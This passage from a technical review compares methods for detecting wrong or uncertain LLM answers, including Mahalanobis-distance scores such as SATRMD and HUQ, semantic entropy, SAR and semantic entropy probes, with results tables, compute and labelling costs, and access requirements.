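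The relative version, ATRMD, subtracts the average distance to a background density. The developer fits this background density to all tokens the model generates for prompts from a general dataset.

Working with tokens also makes the covariance easier to estimate, although Vazhentsev and colleagues don't give this as a reason. Llama 3.1 8B, one of their two main models, has hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Averaging over each of 1,000 summaries gives only 1,000 vectors, too few for an invertible covariance matrix, whereas summaries of 50 tokens each would give 50,000 token vectors. Tokens from the same summary resemble each other, so these vectors carry less information than 50,000 independent ones, but they are still enough to span all 4,096 dimensions.

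Fitting token by token helps much less when answers are short. On MMLU, the researchers limited answers to three tokens, so their 5,000 training questions yield at most 15,000 vectors. If the model wrote two tokens per answer and got 60% of the questions right, the correct answers would yield only 6,000 vectors.

### Keeping only good answers

Vazhentsev and colleagues added the tokens of a training answer to the reference set only if the answer's quality exceeded a threshold. They required an exact match with the reference answer for SciQ, CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8K, and an AlignScore above 0.3 for the other six datasets. This filter keeps most of the model's mistakes out of the reference set.

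Filtering consistently improved both ATMD and ATRMD. The largest gains in PRR, between 0.2 and 0.3, were on TruthfulQA and on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions with long answers.

The exact threshold made little difference on most datasets, but on MedQUAD 0.3 was clearly better than the alternatives. A threshold of 0.1 let in tokens from wrong answers, and 0.8 excluded some tokens from right answers.

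The filter keeps or drops whole answers. If a long medical answer has an AlignScore of 0.6 but contains one false sentence, the tokens of that sentence enter the reference set with the rest. Exact matching drops some correct answers, such as "It's Canberra" when the reference answer is "Canberra". This reduces the training data but doesn't put errors into the density.

### Combining the layers

ATMD usually worked best with hidden states from the middle layers. The exceptions were MMLU and SamSum with Gemma 2 9B, the other main model, where the last layer was best. Since the best layer can change with the task, Vazhentsev and colleagues train a linear regression on the scores from all layers. They call the result SATMD if it uses ATMD and SATRMD if it uses ATRMD, with the S standing for "supervised". The procedure has six steps:

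1. Split the labelled training answers into two parts.
2. Fit each layer's mean and covariance to the tokens of the good answers in the first part. For SATRMD, fit the background densities as well.
3. Compute the layer scores of every answer in the second part, whether good or bad. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each answer gets 32 scores.
4. Reduce these scores to ten numbers with PCA.
5. Train a linear regression to predict the answer's quality, with the sign reversed, from the ten numbers.
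6. Refit the means and covariances on the whole training set.

The method uses PCA because neighbouring layers have similar scores, which can make a regression unstable. For example, a regression might give two such layers weights of 50 and −49. Scores of 10.0 and 10.1 then produce a total of 5.1, but if the second score rises to 10.2, the total falls to 0.2. PCA discards most of these small differences between layers. On most datasets, ten or twenty components worked best, though results changed little above five.

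The density and the regression must be fitted on separate answers because the tokens used to fit the density lie closer to it than new tokens do. For 20,000 independent Gaussian vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the average squared distance is about 4,096 for the vectors used in the fit and about 5,150 for new ones. A regression trained on the same answers as the density would therefore learn from smaller distances than new answers produce.

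The last step brings back a milder version of this mismatch. If it doubles the number of vectors to 40,000, the average distance for new vectors falls from about 5,150 to about 4,560, but the regression learned its weights from the larger distances. If the distances shrink by the same factor at every layer, SATMD still ranks the answers in the same order.

A further version, SATRMD+MSP, gives the regression the answer's probability as an eleventh input:

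$$U(y)=w_0+\sum_{k=1}^{10}w_k z_k+w_P\,P(y\mid x)$$

Here $z_1,\dots,z_{10}$ are the principal components, and training determines the weights $w$. The formula uses the answer's probability rather than its logarithm. For a 50-token summary with a typical token probability of 0.7, this probability is about $2\times10^{-8}$, and a linear model can make little use of differences between such small numbers. Developers who want to score long answers should therefore try the logarithm too.

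### Hybrid uncertainty quantification

Hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ) is another way to combine distance and probability. It uses ranks, so the two scores don't have to be on the same scale. Let $U_1$ be $1-P(y\mid x)$ and $U_2$ be SATMD or SATRMD. The second part of the training data, $\mathcal{T}_2$, serves to choose two thresholds, $\delta_{\min}$ and $\delta_{\max}$, and a weight $\alpha$. The score is

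$$U_{\mathrm{HUQ}}=\begin{cases}R(U_1,\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{ID}}) & \text{if } U_2\le\delta_{\min}\text{ and }U_1\le\delta_{\max}\\ R(U_1,\mathcal{T}_2) & \text{if } U_2\le\delta_{\min}\text{ and }U_1>\delta_{\max}\\ (1-\alpha)\,R(U_2,\mathcal{T}_2)+\alpha\,R(U_1,\mathcal{T}_2) & \text{if } U_2>\delta_{\min}\end{cases}$$

where $R(u,\mathcal{D})$ is the rank of $u$ among the scores in $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{ID}}$ contains the answers in $\mathcal{T}_2$ with $U_2$ no higher than $\delta_{\min}$. These count as in-distribution, or familiar.

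Suppose $\mathcal{T}_2$ has 1,000 answers, 600 of them are familiar, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A familiar answer with a fairly high probability might rank 200th among the 600 and score 200. A familiar answer with a very low probability takes its rank from the full set instead, say 900th. An unfamiliar answer that ranks 800th by distance and 400th by probability scores 600.

The distance therefore does not directly affect the ranking among familiar answers. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that, on familiar articles, RMD had almost no correlation with quality, while perplexity was still correlated with it.

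### What each part contributes

The table shows the PRRs of all the trained versions for Llama 3.1 8B on five datasets. ROUGE-L measures quality on XSum, a set of news articles to summarise.

| Score | XSum | SciQ | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | −0.343 | 0.582 | 0.687 | 0.380 | 0.405 |
| SATMD | 0.189 | 0.385 | 0.293 | 0.587 | 0.623 |
| SATRMD | 0.389 | 0.542 | 0.394 | 0.606 | 0.504 |
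| SATMD+MSP | 0.234 | 0.178 | 0.708 | 0.618 | 0.836 |
| SATRMD+MSP | 0.372 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.642 | 0.816 |
| HUQ-SATMD | −0.326 | 0.577 | 0.683 | 0.540 | 0.552 |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 0.395 | 0.653 | 0.646 | 0.592 | 0.609 |

On TriviaQA, combining the distances with the answer's probability helps little. SATRMD alone is much weaker than MSP, and the two together are only 0.015 better than MSP alone. On MMLU, SATRMD and MSP are each moderately useful alone and much better together.

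Subtracting the background distance matters most on XSum, where HUQ-SATMD does about as badly as MSP alone and HUQ-SATRMD has the best result in the column. For Llama, however, SATMD+MSP had a slightly better average rank than SATRMD+MSP over all the tests (2.50 against 2.56 among the six trained versions), so Vazhentsev and colleagues go a little too far in describing the relative distance as a consistent improvement for every version.

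Adding the probability can also make a score worse than either of its parts. On SciQ, SATMD+MSP had a PRR of 0.178, compared with 0.385 for SATMD and 0.582 for MSP. With Gemma on MMLU, the combination scored 0.320, compared with 0.657 for SATMD and 0.784 for MSP. This may be because the regression is trained to predict quality with a small average error, which doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Developers should therefore compare any combined score with its parts.

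Some models provide no usable probability for the whole answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that most diffusion language models, which refine a text over several passes, aren't trained to provide one. SATRMD needs only hidden states, and that paper uses it as one of its trained baselines.

### Comparison with sampling

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared two of their scores with twelve others on summarisation, reading comprehension, multiple-choice questions, and questions with short or long answers. They drew five answers per question to compute the sample-consistency scores. One of these scores, SAR (shifting attention to relevance), gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the meaning and to samples that resemble the others.

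They graded the outputs of five datasets with both ROUGE-L and AlignScore, so their average ranks cover sixteen comparisons. All five have long outputs, for which agreement between whole texts is a weak signal. The last column of the table averages the ranks over only the other six datasets, from 1 (best) to 14 (worst), with tied scores sharing a rank.

| Score | Llama, all 16 | Gemma, all 16 | Llama, 6 datasets |
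|---|---|---|---|
| SATRMD+MSP | 2.94 | 3.31 | 3.2 |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 3.44 | 3.62 | 3.8 |
| SAPLMA (classifier on hidden states) | 5.50 | 5.19 | 8.8 |
| SAR | 6.50 | 6.38 | 6.5 |
| Degree matrix | 7.19 | 7.69 | 7.2 |
| Perplexity | 7.38 | 6.81 | 8.3 |
| MSP | 7.81 | 8.81 | 4.8 |
| Lexical similarity | 7.81 | 7.00 | 10.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 8.38 | 7.19 | 7.9 |
| EigenScore | 10.44 | 10.50 | 11.2 |

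The two new scores still rank highest without the double counting, but MSP moves up to third, above every sample-consistency score. MSP is also third for Gemma on these six datasets, with an average rank of 4.2.

The advantage over sampling was largest on long answers. On MedQUAD, with Llama as the model and AlignScore as the measure of quality, SATRMD+MSP had a PRR of 0.575, compared with 0.192 for SAR. But on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the new scores were among the worst by AlignScore, with PRRs of 0.016 and 0.048, compared with 0.154 for SAR and 0.242 for perplexity.

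Sampling did slightly better on TriviaQA with Llama, with a PRR of 0.714 for the degree-matrix score and 0.710 for SAR, against 0.702 for SATRMD+MSP. With Gemma, SATRMD+MSP led with 0.790, against 0.776 for SAR. The researchers report no margins of error for these figures, so such small differences may not mean much. On CoQA with Llama, SAR also beat both new scores, with 0.465 against 0.450 for HUQ-SATRMD and 0.419 for SATRMD+MSP.

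More samples might have narrowed the gap, since these tests used five and Kuhn and colleagues used ten for semantic entropy. The tests also don't separate self-consistent errors from inconsistent ones, so they don't show whether token-level distances catch the errors that sampling can't detect. If they do, that would be the strongest reason to use both methods. The researchers didn't test models much larger than 9 billion parameters.

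### Training on other tasks

In all these comparisons, the training and test answers came from the same dataset. For a harder test with Llama, Vazhentsev and colleagues left out one dataset at a time, trained on 400 examples from each of the others, and tested on the one left out. AlignScore was the regression target throughout. The table shows PRRs after training on the same dataset and after training on the others, with AlignScore as the quality measure for SamSum and MedQUAD. MSP and SAR need no training, so they have one value each.

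| Score | SamSum | MedQUAD | TruthfulQA | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.218 | 0.356 | 0.277 | 0.582 | 0.405 |
| SAR | 0.217 | 0.192 | 0.105 | 0.440 | 0.284 |
| SAPLMA | 0.313 → 0.075 | 0.490 → 0.129 | 0.112 → 0.009 | 0.388 → 0.091 | 0.481 → −0.097 |
| SATRMD+MSP | 0.408 → 0.314 | 0.575 → 0.304 | 0.353 → 0.122 | 0.542 → 0.598 | 0.816 → 0.681 |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 0.297 → 0.229 | 0.506 → 0.355 | 0.308 → 0.283 | 0.653 → 0.644 | 0.609 → 0.770 |

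In this test on unfamiliar tasks, HUQ-SATRMD had the best average rank of the eight scores (1.71), followed by MSP (2.29), a baseline that needs no training, and SATRMD+MSP (3.00). But most of HUQ-SATRMD's advantage over MSP came from MMLU. Over the other six comparisons, which include ROUGE-L results for SamSum and MedQUAD, it mostly matched MSP, with an average PRR only 0.006 higher.

Oddly, HUQ-SATRMD did better on MMLU after training on other tasks than after training on MMLU itself. The researchers take the high score as a sign that the method generalises broadly, since the training data contained summaries and free-form answers but no multiple-choice questions. The gap may equally mean that training on MMLU led to a poor choice of weight or thresholds.

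SATRMD+MSP lost much more on TruthfulQA and MedQUAD, where it fell below MSP. Its regression applies the same weights to every answer, even when the distances have a different range on a new task. HUQ can limit the loss because the distance affects only answers beyond the threshold, and then only through its rank.

This is still a fairly mild test of transfer. When SamSum was the test set, for instance, the training data included two other summarisation datasets. A service whose users switched from trivia to programming would face a larger change.

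### Checking individual claims

Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested the method on individual claims in long texts generated by Mistral 7B Instruct. The probability score was claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which considers whether the model's most likely alternative tokens have similar meanings. PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, with false claims as the positive class.

| Score | AUROC | PR-AUC |
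|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.489 | 0.166 |
| Probability of the claim | 0.620 | 0.271 |
| Asking the model whether the claim is true | 0.638 | 0.276 |
| SATRMD | 0.647 | 0.275 |
| CCP | 0.716 | 0.388 |
| SATRMD+CCP | 0.739 | 0.414 |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 0.750 | 0.410 |

SATRMD by itself did only slightly better than the claim's plain probability. It was mainly useful for improving CCP, whose AUROC rose by 0.034 when HUQ combined the two. Random guessing has a PR-AUC equal to the share of false claims, so SAPLMA's near-random result suggests that about one claim in six was false. The test covered a single model and no sample-consistency scores, so it can't show whether distances or agreement between samples work better for claims.

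### Density estimate or classifier?

Without the filter, ATMD uses no labels and is an ordinary density-based score. The filter uses labels only to choose the reference answers. The regression changes the score more fundamentally because its weights can be negative. If wrong answers were closer to the mean than right ones at some layer, training could make a smaller distance at that layer indicate more uncertainty. SATRMD is therefore best described as a supervised predictor of quality that uses density-based inputs.

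SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses labels more directly, training a small neural network to predict from a hidden state whether a statement is true. According to Kang and colleagues, such methods rely on hidden states from true and false answers lying in different regions, which a classifier can learn to separate. A density fitted to correct answers also requires wrong answers to lie farther out than correct ones.

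A developer can also fit one density to right answers and another to wrong ones. If both groups are Gaussian, the log-odds that an answer is wrong depend on the difference between its two squared distances:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{wrong}\mid h)}{p(\text{right}\mid h)}=\tfrac12\big(D^2_{\text{right}}(h)-D^2_{\text{wrong}}(h)\big)+\text{constant}$$

This is quadratic discriminant analysis, a classical classification method. Suppose the right answers have a mean of 0, the wrong ones a mean of 2, and both a variance of 1. A new answer at −3 has a squared distance of 9 from the right answers and 25 from the wrong ones, so it is almost certainly right, but a score based on the right answers alone would flag it.

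*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) applies this two-density design to individual tokens. It computes one distance to the features of correct predictions and another to those of incorrect ones, then trains a calibrator on both distances and the model's confidence. In a model with $L$ layers, each token has $8L-4$ features, or 252 when $L=32$, so the covariance matrices are much smaller than those of full hidden states.

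Once the densities are fitted, SATRMD+MSP learns only eleven weights and a constant from the labels, far fewer parameters than SAPLMA. A neural network with 4,096 inputs and 256 units in its first layer has over a million weights in that layer alone. This may explain why SAPLMA's performance dropped more when Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on other tasks, since a flexible classifier can pick up features specific to its training data. But reducing the hidden state to 32 distances also discards directions that could separate right answers from wrong ones.

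### How strong is the case against SAPLMA?

SATRMD+MSP has a better average rank than SAPLMA, but its score includes the answer's probability and SAPLMA's does not. SATRMD alone is a closer match, and it had a higher PRR than SAPLMA in 13 of the 16 comparisons for Llama but in only 7 for Gemma. With Gemma on TriviaQA, SAPLMA scored 0.667 and SATRMD 0.450. Part of the overall advantage must therefore come from the added probability. Vazhentsev and colleagues don't report results for SAPLMA with the probability added.

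SAPLMA's results also vary between papers. Vazhentsev and colleagues give it a PRR of 0.522 on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, well below SAR's 0.710. Kang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on the same questions and found the opposite order, with 0.726 for SAPLMA and 0.679 for SAR. The studies used different models and grading, and perhaps different training data and layers. A weak result for SAPLMA in one study therefore isn't good evidence that hidden-state classifiers are weak in general.

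*Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026), which introduces a rival method called SIVR, reports weaker results for the distances. In one comparison, SATMD+MSP had an average rank of 5.24, behind SAPLMA (4.46) and another trained detector, TAD (4.33), while SIVR had 2.06. New methods, including SIVR and SATRMD, often do best in the papers that introduce them. The order of the older methods is more informative, because the paper's case for SIVR depends less on it. However, the comparison did not include SATRMD+MSP, the version that Vazhentsev and colleagues put forward in their main results.

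### Labelled against unlabelled methods

SAR and semantic entropy used no training data in these comparisons, while SATRMD+MSP used between 408 and 5,000 labelled answers from each dataset. Kang and colleagues also found that trained methods did best on short answers, which they say is expected because these methods learn from labels. On TriviaQA, SAPLMA, one of the trained methods, had an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.804 for SAR and 0.799 for semantic entropy. On GSM8K, the scores were 0.815, 0.768 and 0.699, in the same order.

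This advantage doesn't require hidden states. LARS trains a separate text model on the question, the answer's tokens and their probabilities. It had an AUROC of 0.861 on TriviaQA and 0.834 on GSM8K, slightly better than SAPLMA on both. It also worked for GPT-4o-mini, whose hidden states are not public, with an AUROC of 0.852 on TriviaQA.

The advantage disappeared on biographies, where each answer contains many claims. For Llama 3 8B, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.651 and LARS 0.677, compared with 0.682 for semantic entropy and 0.698 for asking the model to state its confidence.

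If a developer has a few thousand graded answers from the right task, it is fair to compare the best score that uses them with the best score that doesn't. If the developer has none, the relevant density-based scores are the unfiltered ATMD and ATRMD, which did worse than the filtered versions. Vazhentsev and colleagues did not test whether distances are better inputs than agreement. Such a test would have to give both the same labels, for instance by training one regression on SATRMD's inputs and another on semantic entropy, the degree-matrix score and MSP.

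Some trained detectors don't need graded answers. Semantic entropy probes, which Kang and colleagues describe, are linear classifiers trained to predict from a hidden state whether semantic entropy would be high. Their training labels come from sampled answers, but a new question needs no sampling. Even a perfect probe would miss self-consistent errors, because semantic entropy misses them too. HaloScope starts from an unlabeled mixture of true and false answers. It assumes that false answers vary more and therefore dominate the main directions of variation, uses those directions to guess which answers are false, and trains a classifier on the guesses.

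## What each method costs in computing, labels and access

Most of the work in density-based scoring happens before users ask any questions, whereas sample-consistency scoring requires most of its work for each new question.

The table compares the main scores for a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. It includes two versions of semantic entropy that need less computation. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, estimate semantic entropy from fewer samples, and Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, predict it from hidden states without sampling. The memory figures assume 32-bit numbers and an NLI model of about 400 million parameters, roughly the size of the commonly used DeBERTa-Large.

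| Score | Extra answers per question | Extra memory | Data for the setup | Correctness labels | Access | Refit for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0 | none | none | no | token probabilities | no |
| Count-based semantic entropy | 5–10 | NLI model, 1.6 GB | none | no | text | no |
| SAR | 5 | similarity model | none | no | token probabilities | no |
| Bayesian semantic entropy | about 6 instead of 10 | NLI model, 1.6 GB | 200 questions with sampled answers | no | token probabilities | yes |
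| Semantic entropy probe | 0 | negligible | questions with 10 sampled answers each | no | hidden states | yes |
| RMD on averaged vectors | 0 | 2 matrices, 0.13 GB | 1,000 answers and a background | no | hidden states | yes |
| SATRMD+MSP, HUQ-SATRMD | 0 | 64 matrices, 4.3 GB | 408–5,000 answers and a background | yes | hidden states, token probabilities | yes |

### Measured runtimes

Vazhentsev and colleagues timed the scores on Llama 3.1 8B over all their test questions. The sample-consistency scores used five sampled answers per question.

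| Score | Runtime | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2.10 | – |
| SAPLMA | 2.10 | 0.04% |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 2.21 | 5.3% |
| SATRMD+MSP | 2.26 | 7.6% |
| Factoscope | 8.45 | 300% |
| Lexical similarity | 8.69 | 315% |
| Semantic entropy | 9.47 | 350% |
| Degree matrix | 9.47 | 350% |
| SAR | 16.89 | 700% |

The paper's timings have no units and are labelled "per batch" in one place and "per instance" in another, so only their ratios are useful.

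Lexical similarity needs almost no computation beyond generating five samples, so its extra runtime of 6.59 is roughly the time taken to generate them. This is 3.1 times the runtime of the original answer rather than five times, possibly because the samples are generated in parallel and the question is processed only once.

Semantic entropy adds 0.78 for the NLI model. Comparing every pair of answers in both directions takes 20 runs of that model for five answers and 90 for ten. Semantic entropy can use fewer runs, because each new answer only has to be compared with one member of each group. If all ten answers agree, 18 runs are enough. The degree matrix needs every pair, and its runtime is the same as semantic entropy's, which suggests that the program compared every pair for both scores. SAR takes nearly twice as long as semantic entropy, probably because it also estimates how much each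 token matters to the meaning.

HUQ-SATRMD and SATRMD+MSP use the same distances and the same answer probability, so the small difference between them is probably noise. Factoscope, a neural network trained on features from all layers, takes four times as long as MSP, even though it draws no samples. A method that reads hidden states is therefore fast only if the calculation that follows is simple.

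These averages combine very different tasks. The researchers limited answers to 3 tokens on MMLU and 256 on GSM8K, and longer answers take more compute to sample. Sampling takes the most compute with reasoning models, since each sample needs its own chain of reasoning. If a chain takes 2,000 tokens, five samples add 10,000 tokens to every question.

### Memory and arithmetic for the distances

SATRMD, which combines token-level distances from all layers, needs an inverse covariance matrix for each layer. With 4,096 dimensions, one matrix has $4{,}096^2$, or 16.8 million, entries and takes up 67 MB at 32 bits. The matrices for 32 layers take up about 2.1 GB, and adding a background density doubles this to 4.3 GB. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB at 16 bits, so both sets of matrices together add roughly a quarter to that.

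Computing the distance for one token takes about 16.8 million multiplications per layer, or 0.54 billion for all 32 layers. The model itself does roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, about one for each parameter, so the distances should add about 7% to the work, or 13% with a background. The measured overheads are 5.3% and 7.6%, both below 13% even though both scores use a background. One likely reason is that the model generates tokens one at a time, while a GPU can compute the distances for a whole answer at once, which is more efficient.

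The proportions are similar for a larger model, but the matrices may require another GPU. With 8,192 dimensions and 80 layers, they take up 21 GB, or 43 GB with a background, compared with 140 GB for 70 billion parameters at 16 bits. Projecting each hidden state onto 256 directions first would make every matrix 256 times smaller for a model with 4,096 dimensions, but it might discard the directions in which wrong answers differ from right ones.

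Fitting the matrices takes little computation compared with generating the answers. For a reference set of 2,000 answers of 50 tokens each, storing the hidden states of all 100,000 tokens at every layer would take 26 GB at 16 bits, but a program can add each token's states to running totals and then discard them. Inverting one 4,096-dimensional matrix takes about 69 billion multiplications. Inverting one for each of the 32 layers takes 2.2 trillion, about as many as the model needs to process 275 tokens.

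### When the fitting pays for itself

A developer who fits a density on 2,000 generated answers has to generate them before launch. Drawing five extra samples for every user question produces 2,000 extra answers after 400 questions, and from then on sampling uses more computing.

The break-even point depends on what the developer counts. If the background density requires another 2,000 generated answers, it rises to 800 questions. If five samples take as much computing as 3.1 ordinary answers, as the measured runtimes suggest, it is about 640 questions without those background answers and 1,270 with them. These numbers are small for a service with thousands of users, but not for an internal tool that answers twenty questions a day.

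None of this includes the labels, which, according to Vazhentsev and colleagues, can come from reference answers, human graders or another large model. Exact matching takes almost no effort when a dataset already has reference answers, but real user questions rarely come with any. If a person needs a minute per answer, grading 2,000 answers takes about 33 hours. A judge model is faster, but it adds 2,000 calls, and its mistakes end up in the reference set.

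Fewer labels may be enough. On all datasets except SamSum and MedQUAD, 200 to 500 training examples gave results only slightly worse than 2,000 to 5,000. Even with fewer than 200, HUQ-SATRMD and SATRMD+MSP clearly beat MSP on MedQUAD, GSM8K and MMLU. Generating 200 answers breaks even after 40 questions, and grading them takes a little over three hours. However, the paper says the experiment varied the data for the regression, and doesn't make clear whether the densities were also fitted on the smaller sets. It would be worth testing both the regression and the densities before relying on so few examples.

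The developer has to grade new answers and refit the density-based method whenever the model changes. A new version has different hidden states, so distances to the old mean no longer mean the same thing. Its answers may also differ, so the old grades may not apply. Count-based semantic entropy needs no refitting. If a team replaces its model every month and receives only 300 questions in that time, scoring each question with five samples takes fewer generations than refitting on 2,000 answers.

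Matrices fitted on one task can be much less useful on another. HUQ-SATRMD mostly only matched MSP on unfamiliar tasks, so a developer who lacks the resources to refit for each new task gains little from continuing to use the distances.

### How many samples are enough?

Ciosek and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy detects errors with different numbers of samples. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B on TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ and SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. For each combination they tested 800 questions. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the twelve combinations:

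| Samples | Count-based semantic entropy | Bayesian semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| 2 | 0.677 | 0.749 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.781 |

Count-based entropy is always zero with one sample, so it can't rank anything. With two samples, most questions are tied, while five samples allow seven different values. The gains shrink as more samples are added. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.670 with two samples, 0.706 with three, 0.734 with five and 0.743 with six. Weighting the groups by length-normalised token probabilities hardly changed the averages, which were 0.685 with two samples and 0.765 with five.

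The Bayesian method helps most when there are few samples. If a model answers "Canberra" twice, the count-based entropy is zero, as if two samples could prove that the model never says anything else. The Bayesian method instead treats the probabilities of the meanings as unknown and averages the entropy over all their plausible values. In its simplest form, with $K$ possible meanings, $N$ samples and $c_j$ samples with meaning $j$, the expected entropy is

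$$\mathbb{E}[h]=\psi(1+K\alpha+N)-\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha+c_j}{K\alpha+N}\,\psi(1+\alpha+c_j)$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, a smooth function similar to the logarithm, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the prior belief that all meanings are equally likely. With three possible meanings and $\alpha=1$, the expected entropy is 0.78 nats after two answers of "Canberra" and 0.47 after ten.

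The full method also uses the probabilities of the sampled answers. A meaning must be at least as probable as all its sampled wordings together. If the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, the other two meanings share at most 0.05, and the entropy can't exceed 0.23 nats. If it gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.3, the entropy could be as high as $\log 3\approx 1.10$. This is why the estimate is useful even with one sample, though it then depends only on that answer's probability and is closer to MSP than to a measure of disagreement.

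The calculation needs the probability of the whole answer, including the token that ends it. Ciosek and colleagues found that the earlier code for semantic entropy left this token out, so the probabilities of different answers sometimes added up to more than one. This can make the constraints contradict each other.

In practice, nobody knows how many meanings a question allows. The researchers used 200 training questions per dataset to estimate how common each number of meanings is, then averaged the entropy over the numbers that were still possible given the samples. This step requires no correctness labels.

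### Giving hard questions more samples

The Bayesian method also estimates how uncertain the entropy itself is. A system can therefore stop sampling early on easy questions and continue on hard ones. It draws an answer, updates the estimate, and repeats until the variance falls below a chosen limit. (The inequality in the paper's printed stopping rule points the wrong way, so a developer shouldn't copy it literally.)

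With this rule, the method reached the same AUROC as the earlier estimators with 59% of the samples on average, or about six instead of ten. It doesn't always beat methods that need no samples. With Mistral on NQ, asking the model whether its answer was true had an AUROC of 0.731, which was higher than the Bayesian estimate with two samples (0.705) but lower than with five (0.780).

Computing falls by somewhat less than 41%. A system that decides after each sample whether to draw another can't generate them all in parallel, so users may wait longer even though the model generates less text. Drawing two or three samples at a time would be a reasonable compromise.

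Building the prior also takes computation. Each of the 200 training questions in the paper had 100 sampled answers, so a developer who used them all would need 20,000 generations. The prior saves 4.1 samples per question, so it would take about 4,900 questions to offset those generations. Using fewer samples per training question would require less computation but miss some of the rare meanings. Generating the answers for the experiments took more than a week on one A100 GPU, while estimating the entropies took about 12 minutes on a CPU.

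### Predicting semantic entropy from hidden states

To train a semantic entropy probe, Kossen and colleagues generate a greedy answer to each training question and store one hidden state. They then sample ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and compute the count-based semantic entropy. They divide the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group, choosing the cut-off that makes the entropies within each group as similar as possible. Finally, they train a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state.

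Building the probe's training set of 2,000 questions takes 22,000 generations. Drawing ten samples for every user question would reach the same total after 2,200 questions. The probe has only one weight for each dimension of the hidden state, so running it takes almost no computation.

The researchers tested probes on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, all from 2023 or 2024. The probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95. Some of the highest values came from Llama 2 7B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and are probably misleading because many BioASQ questions have a yes-or-no answer. This limits how much the samples can differ, so a probe can do well by recognising the type of question.

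Another experiment provides better evidence that the probe tracks the model's uncertainty. The researchers trained a probe for Llama 2 7B only on questions without background passages. Adding passages that contained the answers to TriviaQA questions then raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy also fell.

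The probes detected wrong answers about as well as classifiers trained on correctness labels when the training and test tasks were the same. On unseen tasks with short answers, the probes' AUROC was 0.08 to 0.11 higher on average, depending on the model. With long answers, the advantage was 0.02 for Llama 2 70B and 0.06 for Llama 3 70B. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to read from its hidden states than correctness, which also depends on facts outside the model. The probes need less computation than semantic entropy computed from ten samples, but they were less accurate.

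A probe can also read the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. This version predicts semantic entropy only slightly less well. A system could use it to send questions with high predicted semantic entropy to a person or a larger model without first generating an answer, which is impossible with scores based on the finished answer.

### What each interface allows

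Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *TruthTorchLM*, a paper on a software library with more than 30 detection methods, sort the methods by access. Black-box methods need only text, grey-box methods also need token probabilities, and white-box methods need the model's internal states. The scores discussed here fall into these groups as follows:

| Access | Scores |
|---|---|
| Text only | lexical similarity, number of meanings, count-based semantic entropy, degree matrix, eccentricity, kernel language entropy, SelfCheckGPT with NLI, stated confidence |
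| Text and token probabilities | MSP, perplexity, probability-weighted and Bayesian semantic entropy, SAR, semantic density, CoCoA, CCP, LARS |
| Hidden states | MD, RMD, RDE, SATRMD, SAPLMA, EigenScore, semantic entropy probes |

Companies that sell API access to a model don't normally provide its hidden states, which rules out every density-based score in the table. Whether grey-box methods work depends on the provider. In tests by Yaldiz and colleagues, 13 of 16 methods ran on GPT-4o-mini, including several that need token probabilities. The three that didn't were SAPLMA, EigenScore and AttentionScore, which uses the model's attention weights. That result is for one model from 2024, and providers can return different information for different models. A developer should therefore check the exact model's documentation to see what it returns and whether the sampling temperature can be set.

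Methods that don't use the model's probabilities can be nearly as accurate as those that do. On TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini, two text-only scores, kernel language entropy and eccentricity, had AUROCs of 0.820 and 0.817. Semantic entropy had 0.813, and SAR, which needs probabilities, had 0.835. Asking the model to state its confidence, which requires no sampling, scored 0.836. On GSM8K, stated confidence fell to 0.652, while eccentricity scored 0.754, so the text-only method that needs the least computing isn't a safe choice for every task.

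Agnimo and colleagues suggest starting points for each level of access, based on their tests of small open models. With text only, they recommend trying graph scores based on contradiction, including eccentricity, for short factual answers and for the quality of long ones. These scores did less well at detecting claims that the supplied context doesn't support. With token probabilities, they recommend MSP as a baseline and, for short answers, CCP, which needs an NLI model but no samples. With attention weights, AttentionScore is worth trying on answers that must follow a supplied text, but also worth comparing with the number of tokens in the answer, which sometimes did better.

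Anyone who has the model's weights can also score answers that already exist. Agnimo and colleagues had to do this for RAGTruth, which doesn't include the token probabilities of its answers. They ran each question and its stored answer through the model that had generated it and recorded the probability of every token. The same pass also yields the hidden states, and it is faster than generating the answer again because the model can process all the tokens at once. Adding a density-based score to a log of old answers therefore takes little computation, whereas a sample-consistency score requires new samples for each logged question.

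If the original model is available only through an API, researchers can still run its stored answers through a different, open model. The resulting probabilities and distances describe how the open model processes the answer, and may be a poor measure of the original model's uncertainty. They can still help detect errors, as Tan and colleagues found when they trained a classifier on a second model's hidden states.

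## Choosing a score and setting a threshold on one's own data

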